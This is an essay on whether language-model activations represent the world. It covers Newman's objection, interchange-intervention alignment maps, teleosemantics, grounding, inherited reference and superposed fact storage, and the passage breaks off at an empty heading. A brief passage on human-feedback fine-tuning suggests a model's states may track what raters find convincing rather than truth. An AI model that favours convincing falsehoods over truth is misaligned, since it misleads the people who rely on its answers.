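Oslo is north of Paris and Madrid, and Paris is north of Madrid. We can define a relation, "outranks", so that the mug outranks the stapler and the pen, the stapler outranks the pen, and no other cases hold. The objects on the desk then have the same structure as the cities, although none of them has moved. We could also have matched the objects to the cities in any of the other five ways. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting each object with itself, and a relation can include or exclude each pair. That gives 2⁹ = 512 relations, which cover every pattern that one relation could form among any three things. We can therefore find the cities' structure on any desk with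 at least three objects.

So if we learn that the objects on the desk stand in *some* relation with the same structure as the cities, we learn only that there are at least three objects. Newman drew the same conclusion about Russell's account of the external world. Structural correspondence therefore cannot be sufficient for representation. If it were, the desk would represent the three cities, and also any three siblings in order of age. A layer of a language model, which has thousands of activations, would represent almost anything.

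### Attempts to rescue structure

One reply is that only real relations should count. Newman considered this reply himself, and called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the particular objects it relates. "Outranks" is fictitious in this sense, while "heavier than" is not. But Russell could not use the distinction, because he claimed to know nothing about relations in the external world beyond their structure.

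Someone who studies a network is in a better position than Russell. She can choose a relation in advance, such as the distance between two activation patterns, and check whether it matches the similarity of colours. The check could fail, so finding a match is not trivial. But a match does not settle what the activations represent. If the mug is heavier than the stapler and the stapler heavier than the pen, their order by weight is real, and it still matches both the cities and the siblings.

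Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi tried to do without a restricted list of relations by adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the language used to state a theory's structure. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that their proposal in effect needs the restriction anyway.

A different reply is that Newman's objection rests on a misreading of claims about structure. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings. If the claim is only that some relations with a certain structure exist, it amounts to a claim about how many objects there are. But if we know the structure of the relations that actually hold among the objects, we know a good deal, even if we cannot say which objects they are.

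Votsis supports the richer reading with a comparison to counting. We know from arithmetic alone that 133 and 123 make 256, but someone who counts two heaps of stones and gets 256 has learned something about the stones, and would have been wrong if she had miscounted. In the same way, set theory provides every structure that a given number of things could have, and observation picks out one of them. Votsis accepts that many relations share the structure we find, and thinks scientific realists have to accept this. That may be acceptable in a theory of knowledge, but it leaves the main question for a theory of content open, because a pattern of activations that fits colours and latitudes equally well is not yet about either.

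People also overstate the objection. Philosophers often express a theory's structure with a Ramsey sentence, which replaces each theoretical term with "there is something such that" and keeps the words for observable things. M-Phi's *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) lists among common confusions the idea that, according to Newman, such a sentence states only how many things there are. The sentence is also false if any of the theory's observable consequences is false. In 1985 William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman gave a version of the objection that accounts for this. If a theory is consistent and all its observable consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence is true as long as there are enough objects, so all the sentence adds about the unobservable world is that there are enough objects.

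In a letter to Newman, Russell said he had been wrong to claim that we can know only structure, but scholars disagree about how much he gave up. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* (Pashby 2015) argues that Russell already had an answer, because he held that we perceive some relations. *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2018) suggests that the published letter may be missing a crucial "not". Smithson (2017), in *Newman’s Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, reports a common complaint that replies to Newman abandon the spirit of structural realism. This complaint is less of a problem for theorists of representation, since most of them never claimed that structure was sufficient.

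Isaac thinks the objection takes the mathematics too literally. He compares talk of isomorphism to an allegory, in which only some details of the story carry over to its deeper meaning. In his view, we should keep the idea that the parts of two things correspond and that relations among the parts mirror each other, but not the mathematician's freedom to define any relation she likes. Even mathematicians ask about isomorphism only after settling which relations matter. For example, we can pair the whole numbers with the fractions one to one, but their usual orders do not match, because there is another fraction between any two fractions but no whole number between 2 and 3. We could define a new order for the fractions that does match, but the usual orders would still not match.

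Isaac also asks for a reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that produces it. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had such a reason in the 1950s when they recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They knew that the wiring from the eye carried the layout of a scene into the cortex, but not which features the cells responded to. Spots of light and dark had no effect, but when a slide went too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's field of view and a cell fired. The correspondence they found between cells and moving edges at particular angles was a discovery, which "outranks" could not be.

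Training gives a network such a mechanism too, so Isaac's two requirements exclude the desk but not language models. But a mechanism only explains why a match exists, and the match can still have no effect on what the system does. If a rat's diet slightly tinted its neurons, their colours might correspond to the places where it had eaten without affecting anything the rat did.

### Any algorithm in any network

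Philosophers of computation have a similar problem in deciding when a physical system runs a program. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that if a mapping between states is enough, every physical system runs every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine with a limited number of states. We can create such a mapping by dividing the system's history into stretches and labeling each with the state the machine should be in. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) is among the works that require more than a mapping. It requires causal abstraction, which means that a change to one of the program's variables must have the same effect, after translation, as the corresponding change to the physical system. Labels added after the fact do not meet this requirement, because they do not specify what would have happened if something had been different.

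Researchers can apply this stricter standard to neural networks because they can change the activations. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and must answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. It might check each pair separately and then compare the results. To test this, a researcher picks the part of a layer that she thinks records whether the first pair match. She runs the network on A A B B, for which the right answer is yes, and on A B C C. Then she copies that part's activations from the second run into the first. If she is right, the network now treats the first pair as mismatched and answers no. The proportion of such swaps that give the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

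The record may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map. This is a reversible function that turns the layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They swap some of the new numbers, convert the result back into activations and let the rest of the network run. In a widely used version of the method, the map has to be linear, roughly a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as we like. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network under five assumptions:

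1. The inputs form a list, even if an endless one, as all finite texts do.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. From every layer, the network can reach each possible answer, given suitable activations.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each step of the algorithm its own place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task correctly for every input.

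The proof relies on there being more real numbers than items on any list. We assign one step of the algorithm to a layer. Since the inputs form a list, so do the states that the layer can reach, and we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. We choose an alignment map that writes a state's number into every position of the new list. Each position then identifies the whole state, which is enough to work out the value of any variable in the algorithm.

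Suppose a researcher takes the number for "first pair match" from state 7 and inserts it into state 12. No input produces this mixture, so we can choose which activations it turns back into. Suppose the algorithm's answer for the mixture is no. By the third assumption, some activations make the rest of the network output no, and there are uncountably many of them, since a small enough change to the activations leaves the output the same. The mixtures can be put in a list, so there are always unused activations that give the right answer. When we do this for every mixture, the network passes every test, because we have built the algorithm's answers into the map. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, which requires perfect knowledge of the network.

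The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone could find it, so the experiments with learned maps are more worrying. On the matching-pairs task, a complex map reached more than 80% accuracy with a small untrained network. The team also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this. Yet non-linear maps perfectly aligned an algorithm for the task with untrained models of every size, including sizes that failed to learn the task when trained. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but the most complex map gave near-perfect results at every stage, starting from random weights.

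A network with random weights has not learned an algorithm for finding the recipient of a mango, so high accuracy with an unrestricted map is no evidence that a trained network has learned one. The maps did fail one check, with low accuracy on test sentences containing names that were absent from the sentences used to fit the maps.

Alignment can fail again if the map must be linear. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only with the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Linear maps did markedly worse at the third layer of the matching-pairs network, which seemed to show where the network stored its intermediate results. This difference between layers vanished with non-linear maps.

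Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly. Some language models represent the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix, and other evidence suggests that certain grammatical structures are not linear either. A linear search might miss such a variable or capture only part of it. The restriction also may not fully prevent a map from learning the task itself, since linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network. The method cannot show that information is stored linearly, because it assumes this from the start. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear encoding after seeing their results, but admit that they cannot justify this formally. They see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

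With both Newman's theorem and the alignment theorem, we supply the match ourselves, by choosing a relation after seeing the structure we want or a map after seeing the algorithm. The alignment theorem is even closer to Demopoulos and Friedman's version of Newman's theorem, which holds a theory's observable consequences fixed and leaves everything else free. Sutter and colleagues similarly fix what counts as the input and the answer, require the answers to be right, and leave everything in between free.

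But the new theorem also applies to a more demanding kind of match. An alignment has to predict what happens when someone interferes with the network, whereas "outranks" has no consequences for the desk. Many people had hoped that this requirement would rule out trivial mappings. The theorem also assumes more than a sufficient number of parts, and its assumptions hold only approximately in practice. For instance, computers store activations with limited precision, so a real layer lacks the unlimited spare states that the proof relies on. Researchers can also test an alignment map on new cases, as they did with the unfamiliar names, because it is a function rather than a list of pairs.

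Sutter and colleagues matched networks with algorithms rather than with the world. A network could really be using their algorithm without any of its states being about Juana. But Geiger and colleagues think that what a state represents depends partly on its role in a computation, so if we attribute too many computations to a network, we may also attribute too many representations to it. They recommend judging such claims by how well the claims generalise and predict.

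### Structure that a system uses

The rat's place cells differ from the desk because the rat uses the correspondence to find its way. Many philosophers therefore also require that a correspondence be used, and Nicholas Shea's version is that it must be exploitable. Williams draws on Shea to propose two tests. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether the relations among the inner items affect later processing. The second, success relevance, is whether the system succeeds at its task because those relations correspond to the outer ones.

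Shea gives an example of a match that fails the test of causal sensitivity. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to correspond to some relation among things in a person's surroundings. But nothing in the brain responds to these differences in shade, so the shades do not represent that relation. A match can also fail the test of success relevance. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between the patterns, the distances between the asteroids do not help explain how the frog catches flies.

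The following program passes both tests. It takes two heights on the mountain, uses the fitted line to compute a temperature for each, and reports which place is colder. Given 1 km and 2 km, it computes 8.5 and 2.0, compares them and picks the second. If we swapped the two numbers before the comparison, the program would pick the first, so the relation between them affects the result. The answer is right because the order of the numbers matches the order of the real temperatures. The numbers 15, 8.5 and 2.0 are also in the same order as the latitudes of Oslo, Paris and Madrid, but that doesn't affect whether the program is right about the mountain.

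Language models are harder to test, because nobody wrote the comparison into them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) provide some of the best evidence on causal sensitivity that Williams discusses. They gave language models a question about the capital of France with its answer, followed by the same question about Poland. In certain layers, the network added a particular vector to the activations, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added this vector while the network was processing other prompts, it tended to produce "Beijing" where it had been about to produce "China", and "Mogadishu" instead of "Somalia".

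The intervention often failed to change the answer but moved the right capital up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. In 37% of cases it had no effect, although it failed less often for other relations, such as turning a verb into its past tense. Since the same vector worked for many countries, the step from a country to its capital seems to have a fairly consistent direction in activation space. Later processing responds to this direction, whereas there is no such evidence for the colours of neurons. The experiment does not show that the network measures the step from France to Paris and then takes the same step from Poland. Williams suggests this mechanism but calls it speculative. The network would be using a relation between two vectors in the full sense only if it worked this way.

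Whether a network can do this depends partly on its design. Mallory argues that relations among vectors represent relations among things only if some operation in the network acts on those relations among vectors. The plain fitted line has no such operation. Its outputs are in the right order, but it handles one height at a time and never compares two results. Mallory calls a system of this kind analogue and reserves the term "structural representation" for those that also use the relations. This distinction marks a real difference between the line and the program that compares two temperatures, though Corey Maley rejects it.

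Transformers, the design behind most current language models, have a suitable operation in their attention heads, which pass information between tokens. An attention head takes the dot product of two vectors, multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The dot product of (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) is 0.9, while that of (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9) is 0.1. The result therefore depends on how the two vectors relate, and it influences how much one token contributes to the processing of another. Older recurrent networks compress everything they have read into a single vector and, Mallory says, have no operation that compares embeddings in this way.

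An operation that can use relations between vectors may not use the ones that interest a researcher. An attention head multiplies the vectors by learned weights before taking their dot product, so distances that stand out on a plot may not affect its output. Williams therefore recommends testing case by case whether a model is causally sensitive to a relation. Evidence that a model responds to the offset between the vectors for a country and its capital does not show that it responds to distances between the vectors for colours.

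Success relevance is harder to establish for models that process only text. People use "navy" and "turquoise" in ways that reflect how the colours look, so the statistics of colour words share some of the colours' structure. Activations that match the colours will therefore tend to match the statistics too. Williams points out that the model may be using only the match with the word statistics, which would make the match with the colours a side effect. Showing that the activations affect the output does not settle which match the model uses, because they would affect it either way. The answer depends on what counts as success for the model, and its training is the natural place to look for that.

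## What training makes a network's states about, and how they can be wrong

Philosophers first used animals as examples to work out how a system's history could determine what counts as success. Their usual example is a frog, which snaps its tongue at small dark things that fly past. Flies produce a state in the frog's nervous system that triggers the snap, so the state seems to represent a fly. But bees sometimes produce the same state, and it is hard to explain why a frog that snaps at a bee has made a mistake.

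### Why information is not enough

One thing carries information about another when its presence makes the other more probable. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. Millière and Buckner use the example of a frog to show what is wrong with the simplest theory of content, on which a state represents whatever it carries information about.

Suppose the frog's state occurs a hundred times in a summer, 95 times because of a fly and five times because of a bee. When the state occurs, there is a 95% chance that a fly is present, but it is certain that a fly or a bee is present. If a state's content is the information it carries, this state means FLY-OR-BEE, and the frog was right all hundred times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If we can always add the cause of an apparent error to the content with an "or", the state can never be wrong, and so it does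 not represent anything.

The extra unit in the bent model of air temperature raises a similar difficulty. It outputs 1 at a height of 12 km. Since air pressure falls with height, this output carries information about pressure as well as height.

Theories of content therefore add a condition about use. In Millière and Buckner's version, the information condition requires that things of a certain kind reliably cause the state. The use condition requires that the state guide later processing in a way that suits things of that kind, so that changing the state changes the behaviour in an intelligible way. This excludes correlations that don't affect later processing, such as those involving the colours of neurons. It does not resolve the case of the frog, which uses the state in the same way whether a fly or a bee caused it.

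The most popular solution appeals to function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Hearts still exist partly because pumping helped earlier animals survive, but the noise made no such contribution. According to the selected-effects theory, pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping fails at something it is supposed to do. Teleosemantic theories, developed by Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others, apply this idea to representation. On these theories, a state represents a feature of the world if evolution or learning preserved it because it carried information about that feature.

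*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) illustrates this with neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. In Kanizsa's triangle, three notched discs make people see a triangle whose sides are not on the page. Some of these neurons fire even though there is no edge. Evolution selected them for detecting edges, so they are malfunctioning and therefore misrepresent. A state also doesn't have to be right most of the time to represent something. A prey animal's alarm may go off mostly when no predator is near and still represent a predator, because a false alarm does little harm while a missed predator can be fatal.

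Williams, following Shea, accounts for the frog's mistake by asking which property of the frog's targets explains why frogs kept the habit of snapping at them. Little black flying things fed frogs only because they tended to be flies, so a frog fails when it catches one that is not a fly, or not nutritious. Some uncertainty remains, because "fly" and "nutritious object" explain the habit about equally well. If frogs can digest bees, snapping at a bee is a mistake on the first description but not the second. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to demand complete precision here, since theories of content are meant to explain behaviour.

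### Testing for misrepresentation

Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could look for misrepresentation in a language model. Their example is a state that records whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Suppose a model has to continue "The key to the cabinets". The next word should be "is", but the plural noun just before the gap may lead the model to prefer "are". The test has four steps:

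1. Train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the activations at one layer whether the subject is singular or plural, then check it on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the activations carry the information.
2. Remove the information about number and leave the rest intact. If the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, the model was using that information.
3. Find a sentence with a singular subject for which the unaltered model wrongly produces a plural verb, and see whether the probe classifies the activations as plural.
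4. If it does, shift the activations until the probe classifies them as singular, again leaving other information intact. If the model now produces a singular verb, the incorrect record of the subject's number probably caused the error.

Lasri and colleagues carried out the second step in a 2022 study, cited by Millière and Buckner, in which erasing information about grammatical number impaired a model's agreement between subjects and verbs. The third step can also show that the record was right and the error arose in using it, as when the probe classifies the activations as singular but the model still produces "are".

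Even a positive result at every step is only defeasible evidence of misrepresentation, because the test relies on a theory about what the state is supposed to track. A sceptic could say that the state means "plural subject, or singular subject close to a plural noun", which would make it correct for "The key to the cabinets". This reading is disjunctive, like FLY-OR-BEE, and the probe and the intervention cannot rule it out because it fits all their results. The training history gives a reason to reject it. Verbs in written text nearly always agree with their subjects, so the state helped to lower the loss when it matched the subject and raised it when it matched the wrong noun.

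Training on text would select for tracking grammatical number because it is a feature of language. It is less clear whether such training can also select for tracking things outside language, such as capitals, coconuts or the weather.

### What the loss depends on

Shea identifies three processes that can preserve a disposition and so determine what counts as success: natural selection, contribution to the survival of a single organism, and learning from feedback. Training a neural network is learning from feedback, since the parameters have their final values because of how they affected the loss. To find out what the network's states have the function of tracking, we need to know what the loss depended on.

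A weather model's loss, like the fitted line's, can compare predictions with instrument readings, whereas a language model's pretraining loss depends only on text, whether or not the text is true. Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a short while the news does not spread. Most people still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and so does a language model that nobody has retrained. This answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name capitals, but it is as good as before if the task is to predict the next token, because what people write has not changed. The network computes the same thing under either description of its task, so we cannot choose between them by looking at its activations. Williams looks to training instead, and concludes that pretraining preserves a disposition to give statistically probable continuations.

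The weather model has a similar problem. Suppose the sun was shining on the thermometer on the mountain and raised every reading by 2 degrees. Least squares would then have given the line T = 17 - 6.5h. This line misses the new readings by the same amounts as the original line missed the original readings, so its loss is still 0.16, but it is about 2 degrees too warm for the air. A weather model's loss depends directly on readings and only indirectly on the weather, just as a language model's loss depends directly on text and only indirectly on Poland.

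Anyone who thinks a pretrained language model's states are only about text therefore has to explain why a weather model's states are about more than instrument readings. One possible explanation is that people use thermometers to find out about the air. Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions may give some artificial systems their functions. But then the model's content depends on people's purposes, so it is no longer clearly original.

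Another possible explanation is that a thermometer reading depends closely on the temperature at one place and time, while words have a much looser connection with what they refer to. Williams mentions the suggestion that a network's states might carry information about coconuts because they correlate with the word "coconut". He replies that people often talk about things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional. This is a serious difficulty for the information condition, but it is worse for some subjects than for others. What people write about national capitals usually follows the facts, but an occurrence of "coconut" is almost no evidence of whether a coconut is nearby. If closeness of dependence is what matters, pretrained states could be about the world on some subjects and only about text on others.

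Bender and Koller's octopus, which knows the islanders' world only through their telegraph signals, illustrates the view that such states are only about text. Bender and Koller expected it to fail if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that current language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so they allow that the islanders might never notice that the octopus is answering in place of a person. The example still has force if the octopus goes undetected, because even if every reply makes sense to the islanders, it seems that only they give the signals any meaning.

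Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that signals and texts carry information about the world, because people who live in the world produce them. Even the order of words can reflect the order of events, as in "veni, vidi, vici". An indirect connection is also enough for much human thought. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they learned about it from others. This is a good answer to the complaint that the octopus has no connection at all with coconuts. But it does not settle the question of function, because nothing about coconuts has ever determined whether the octopus's replies counted as successes.

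### Feedback from the world and from people

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, fine-tuning can supply the missing function. The journal version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), published three years later, sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world regardless of how anyone interprets it. The state must stand in a suitable causal-informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying this information. The paper argues that language models can meet both conditions.

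They distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict tokens, from the ultimate functions it fulfils by doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's responses by criteria that usually include truthfulness. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict these rankings, and further training adjusts the language model to get higher scores from it. If internal states survive this process because they help the model give accurate answers, they acquire the function of tracking the facts that make those answers accurate. When such a state doesn't match the facts, it misrepresents them.

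Suppose we change the octopus story so that an islander asks how to build a shelter, follows the octopus's instructions, and sends back a particular signal if the shelter collapses. The octopus then changes whatever in its processing led to those instructions. After many rounds, some of its states exist partly because they led to shelters that stayed up, even though the octopus has never seen a shelter.

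*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, challenges this argument on teleosemantic grounds. It argues that the states of a pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgments of outputs. In the octopus story, fine-tuning would be like an islander reporting whether the instructions look sound without ever building the shelter. The octopus would then keep the states that lead to instructions she finds convincing.

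The Kraków case supports the challenge. A rater who hasn't heard about the move will prefer "Warsaw" to "Kraków", and the reward model will learn to predict that preference. The facts affect the feedback only through what the rater believes. Raters score a convincing falsehood as highly as a truth, so the feedback fits TRUE-OR-CONVINCING at least as well as TRUE. Defenders of fine-tuning can fairly reply that raters follow instructions to reward truthful answers, that their beliefs are often correct, and that a state may have a function it sometimes fails to fulfil. But the frog had a stronger connection to its target. Its habit survived because its prey was nutritious, whatever anyone believed about the prey.

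The challenge is much weaker where feedback does not depend on what people believe. If developers run a program that a model has written and reward the model when the program works, the result can surprise everyone involved. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Developers train these models on images, language, the positions of the robot's parts and records of its actions. At least some of the resulting states persist because they help the system choose actions that have the intended effects on the world.

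Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that training on images is enough to make a model's states about the world. Their example is CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Its training rewards correct matches, and they see no obvious way for this to select for tracking anything beyond the pictures and captions themselves. They conclude that a text-only model with the right fine-tuning could have states about the world when CLIP has none. This conclusion depends on a strict reading of CLIP's loss. Photographs depend on what was in front of the camera much as weather readings depend on the air, so anyone who accepts that a weather model's states are about the weather has some reason to think CLIP's states could be about the things photographed.

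Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining may be enough in narrow domains such as board games. A model that learns only from records of moves may have to track the position on the board to predict the next move. Because the rules leave little room for the records to depart from the facts of the game, a state that tracks the text can more easily track the game too. What people write about Poland has no comparable constraint keeping it accurate.

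*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* adds that a system's states need not be about the world for it to have abilities that matter in the world, at least where understanding is concerned. This seems right for many practical purposes, because a state that tracks well-informed beliefs about capitals will usually lead to the right answer. But what a state means affects what counts as an error. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw, then until the news spread, a state meaning that Warsaw is the capital would be false, while a state meaning that people believe Warsaw is the capital would be true.

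### Objections to the whole approach

Critics have also questioned whether information and selection are enough for content in any system. Coelho Mollo and Millière list five things that people mean by "grounding". A representation may be linked to perception and action, to other representations, to a body of knowledge, to what partners in a conversation take for granted, or, in referential grounding, to the thing in the world that it is about. They hold that only referential grounding bears on whether a network's vectors have meaning of their own, and that a teleosemantic theory can account for it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the teleosemantic theory leaves the problem unsolved.

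In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wolfgang Stegemann denies that causes and functions can explain meaning. He says that meaning enters a language model from outside, through the people who write the training texts, set the targets and interpret the outputs. A thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and he thinks a more complicated set of causes would make no difference in principle. His point about understanding doesn't count against Coelho Mollo and Millière, who explicitly do not claim that a system with contentful states understands anything. But Stegemann is right that they assume, without argument, that some natural relation can explain content.

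Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, asks how a language model differs from a PID controller, a common device that might keep an oven at a set temperature. Engineers also tune the controller's internal states so that they guide successful behaviour. The same question applies to the fitted line. Training gave its slope the value -6.5 because this matched how the thermometer readings fell with height, and the slope also helps determine the line's outputs. So a teleosemantic theory seems to give the slope a content of its own, and it would explain why the line is about a mountain rather than a prepaid card even if everyone forgot who fitted it.

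Defenders of the theory can accept this result, since they do not think content requires a mind. But it makes their conclusion about language models less remarkable. If a two-parameter line can have original content, the interesting question is which contents a particular system has. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that these may not correspond to human concepts, because training rewards a model for different things from those that shaped human thought. One such content might be "what a typical rater would accept". A probe trained on human labels such as "true" and "false" could then find a good match and still mislead researchers about what the state tracks.

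### Reference inherited from other speakers

The words that a model produces may have another source of content, because they referred to things long before the model used them. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of earlier uses, going back to when someone first gave the bearer that name. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still use the name to refer to him, and so can someone whose beliefs about him are mostly false. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, argue that a language model's words could refer to things in the same way if the model counts as part of a linguistic community whose words have the right history.

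On this view, the octopus's signal "coconut" could refer to coconuts because the islanders used it that way. In the Kraków case, if the model's words mean what they ordinarily mean in English, the sentence "The capital city of Poland is Warsaw" becomes false when the capital moves, whether the activations behind it were tracking Poland, beliefs about Poland or word frequencies.

The main objection is that reference requires intentions. Kripke himself held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. His example was someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, which starts a new chain instead of continuing the old one. Ostertag (2025) raises this as a problem for language models because it is unclear whether they can have such intentions. Bender and Koller stress that the octopus does not intend to communicate.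 If meaning depends on such intentions, a model's outputs are like words that ants happen to trace in the sand, which mean something only to a person who reads them.

Millière and Buckner describe several replies. Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can take the place of the intention, because developers build language models to continue existing patterns of use, and this secures the continuity that Kripke wanted. Pepp (2025) drops the requirement of an intention altogether, arguing that children and people who refer to something involuntarily can pass on reference by mechanical repetition. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) compare language models to cultural technologies such as libraries, whose contents mean something because people wrote them. Emma Borg (2025) thinks inherited links are enough to give a model's sentences their standard meaning in the language, though the model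 has no original intentionality.

These replies make a good case for familiar words, but Lederman and Mahowald also identify a harder problem. A language model can draw a picture out of typed characters and introduce a new name for one part of it. No earlier speaker used that name for that part, so the model has no reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald respond that we may credit a model with beliefs and intentions if this gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour. Pepp suggests that a more basic ability to have a particular object in mind might be enough. Both proposals require more of the model than a place in a chain of uses, so they bring back some of what the inheritance view seemed to avoid.

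*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that a model's lack of direct perception does not settle whether its words refer. It objects that a purely historical account risks making reference seem to require too little, only a chain from a token back through the training data to a human use and then to an object. For example, if a program picks English words at random and puts them into grammatical order, each word has such a chain behind it. But Coelho Mollo and Millière count the outputs of random sentence generators among the things that have meaning only for an interpreter.

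This makes sense if we separate a sentence's meaning from its use to make a claim. If the random program produces "Warsaw is in Poland", the sentence is true in English, but the program has no state that represents Warsaw's location, and its next sentence could just as easily be "Warsaw is in Peru". Inherited reference can therefore explain how a model's output can be true or false, but it does not show that anything inside the model represents the facts. A false output also need not come from a mistaken state.

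### The same numbers without the training

If content depends on history, two physically identical systems could differ in content. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of himself. Teleosemantic theories imply that the duplicate's states represent nothing at first, because neither evolution nor learning selected them for anything.

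Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a computer that fills a file with random numbers, which happen to match the parameters of a fully trained language model. For a network with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, the chance of this is one in 2 to the power of 2.8 trillion. The two networks give the same probabilities for every input, so users could not tell them apart. Coelho Mollo and Millière still hold that only the trained network has states about the world. Because nothing has given the random network's states a function, they see no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others incorrect.

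This case does not refute the account. It seems odd that only one of the two networks represents a city when both answer "Warsaw" by the same calculation, but other functions depend on history in the same way. A pebble that happens to be shaped like a key might open a lock, but if it then breaks in the lock, it has not failed at its job, because it never had one. People could still use the pebble as a key and the random file as a chatbot, in which case the file's outputs would have at least the content that users gave them.

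The historical account also applies to ordinary copies. When an engineer copies a trained model to another computer, the numbers in the new file have their values because training produced those values in the original. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the random network could acquire content of its own fairly quickly, since even brief fine-tuning would begin to give its states functions.

The coincidence will never happen, but it shows a limit on what experiments on a network can establish, because all four steps of the test for grammatical number would give the same results on both files. Probes and interventions can show what information a state carries and how the network uses it. If the historical account is right, a researcher also needs to know how the network got its parameters to show that the state represents anything, or that an error is a misrepresentation.

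In another variant, one network is pretrained and fine-tuned, while another is only pretrained but happens to end up with the same parameters. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the second network could have content, but only content that pretraining can provide. Suppose that pretraining selects for tracking text about capitals, and that fine-tuning, with feedback that depends on the facts, selects for tracking the capitals themselves. If Poland moved its capital, then in the following weeks the same pattern of activations would be an error in the first network and correct in the second.

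## How facts are stored in a network's parameters

When someone asks a language model for the capital of Poland, it computes new activations to produce the answer "Warsaw". Its parameters were already there, so they are the obvious place to look for what the network kept from training. But many parameters contribute to every answer, and it is unclear whether any group of them represents the fact that Warsaw is the capital. The network may only have a disposition to answer "Warsaw", without storing the fact as a separate item. This affects what can be true or false inside a network, because if no part of it represents this fact, no part would become false if Poland moved its capital.

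### Two facts in two weights

An associative memory returns a stored value when it receives the matching key. A very small one, with two weights, can store whether each of two cities is a national capital, using 1 for yes and -1 for no. Let the key for Warsaw be (1, 0) and the key for Kraków (0.6, 0.8). The keys overlap, as the vectors for two Polish cities might in a language model. To store a fact we multiply its key by its value, and to store both facts we add the results:

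1 × (1, 0) + (-1) × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, -0.8).

To read a fact back, we take the dot product of its key with the weights. Warsaw gives 1 × 0.4 + 0 × (-0.8) = 0.4, and Kraków gives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (-0.8) = -0.4. Both signs are right, but the stored values were 1 and -1. The readings are smaller in magnitude because the dot product of the two keys is 0.6, so each reading also includes 0.6 times the other fact's value. This gives 1 - 0.6 for Warsaw and -1 + 0.6 for Kraków.

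Neither weight is a record of either fact. The 0.4 combines 1 from Warsaw with -0.6 from Kraków. The -0.8 comes from Kraków alone, but it is only part of what that fact contributed. Storage is superposed when several facts share the same weights in this way. We can't tell which facts were stored without knowing which keys the system uses, since storing 0.4 under the key (1, 0) and -0.8 under the key (0, 1) would produce the same two weights.

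We can still change one fact without changing the other. Adding 1.75 to the second weight gives (0.4, 0.95), which raises the reading for Kraków to 1 and leaves Warsaw's at 0.4. Adding 1.4 times Kraków's key to the weights instead also raises Kraków's reading to 1, but it raises Warsaw's to 1.24.

### An argument against separate beliefs

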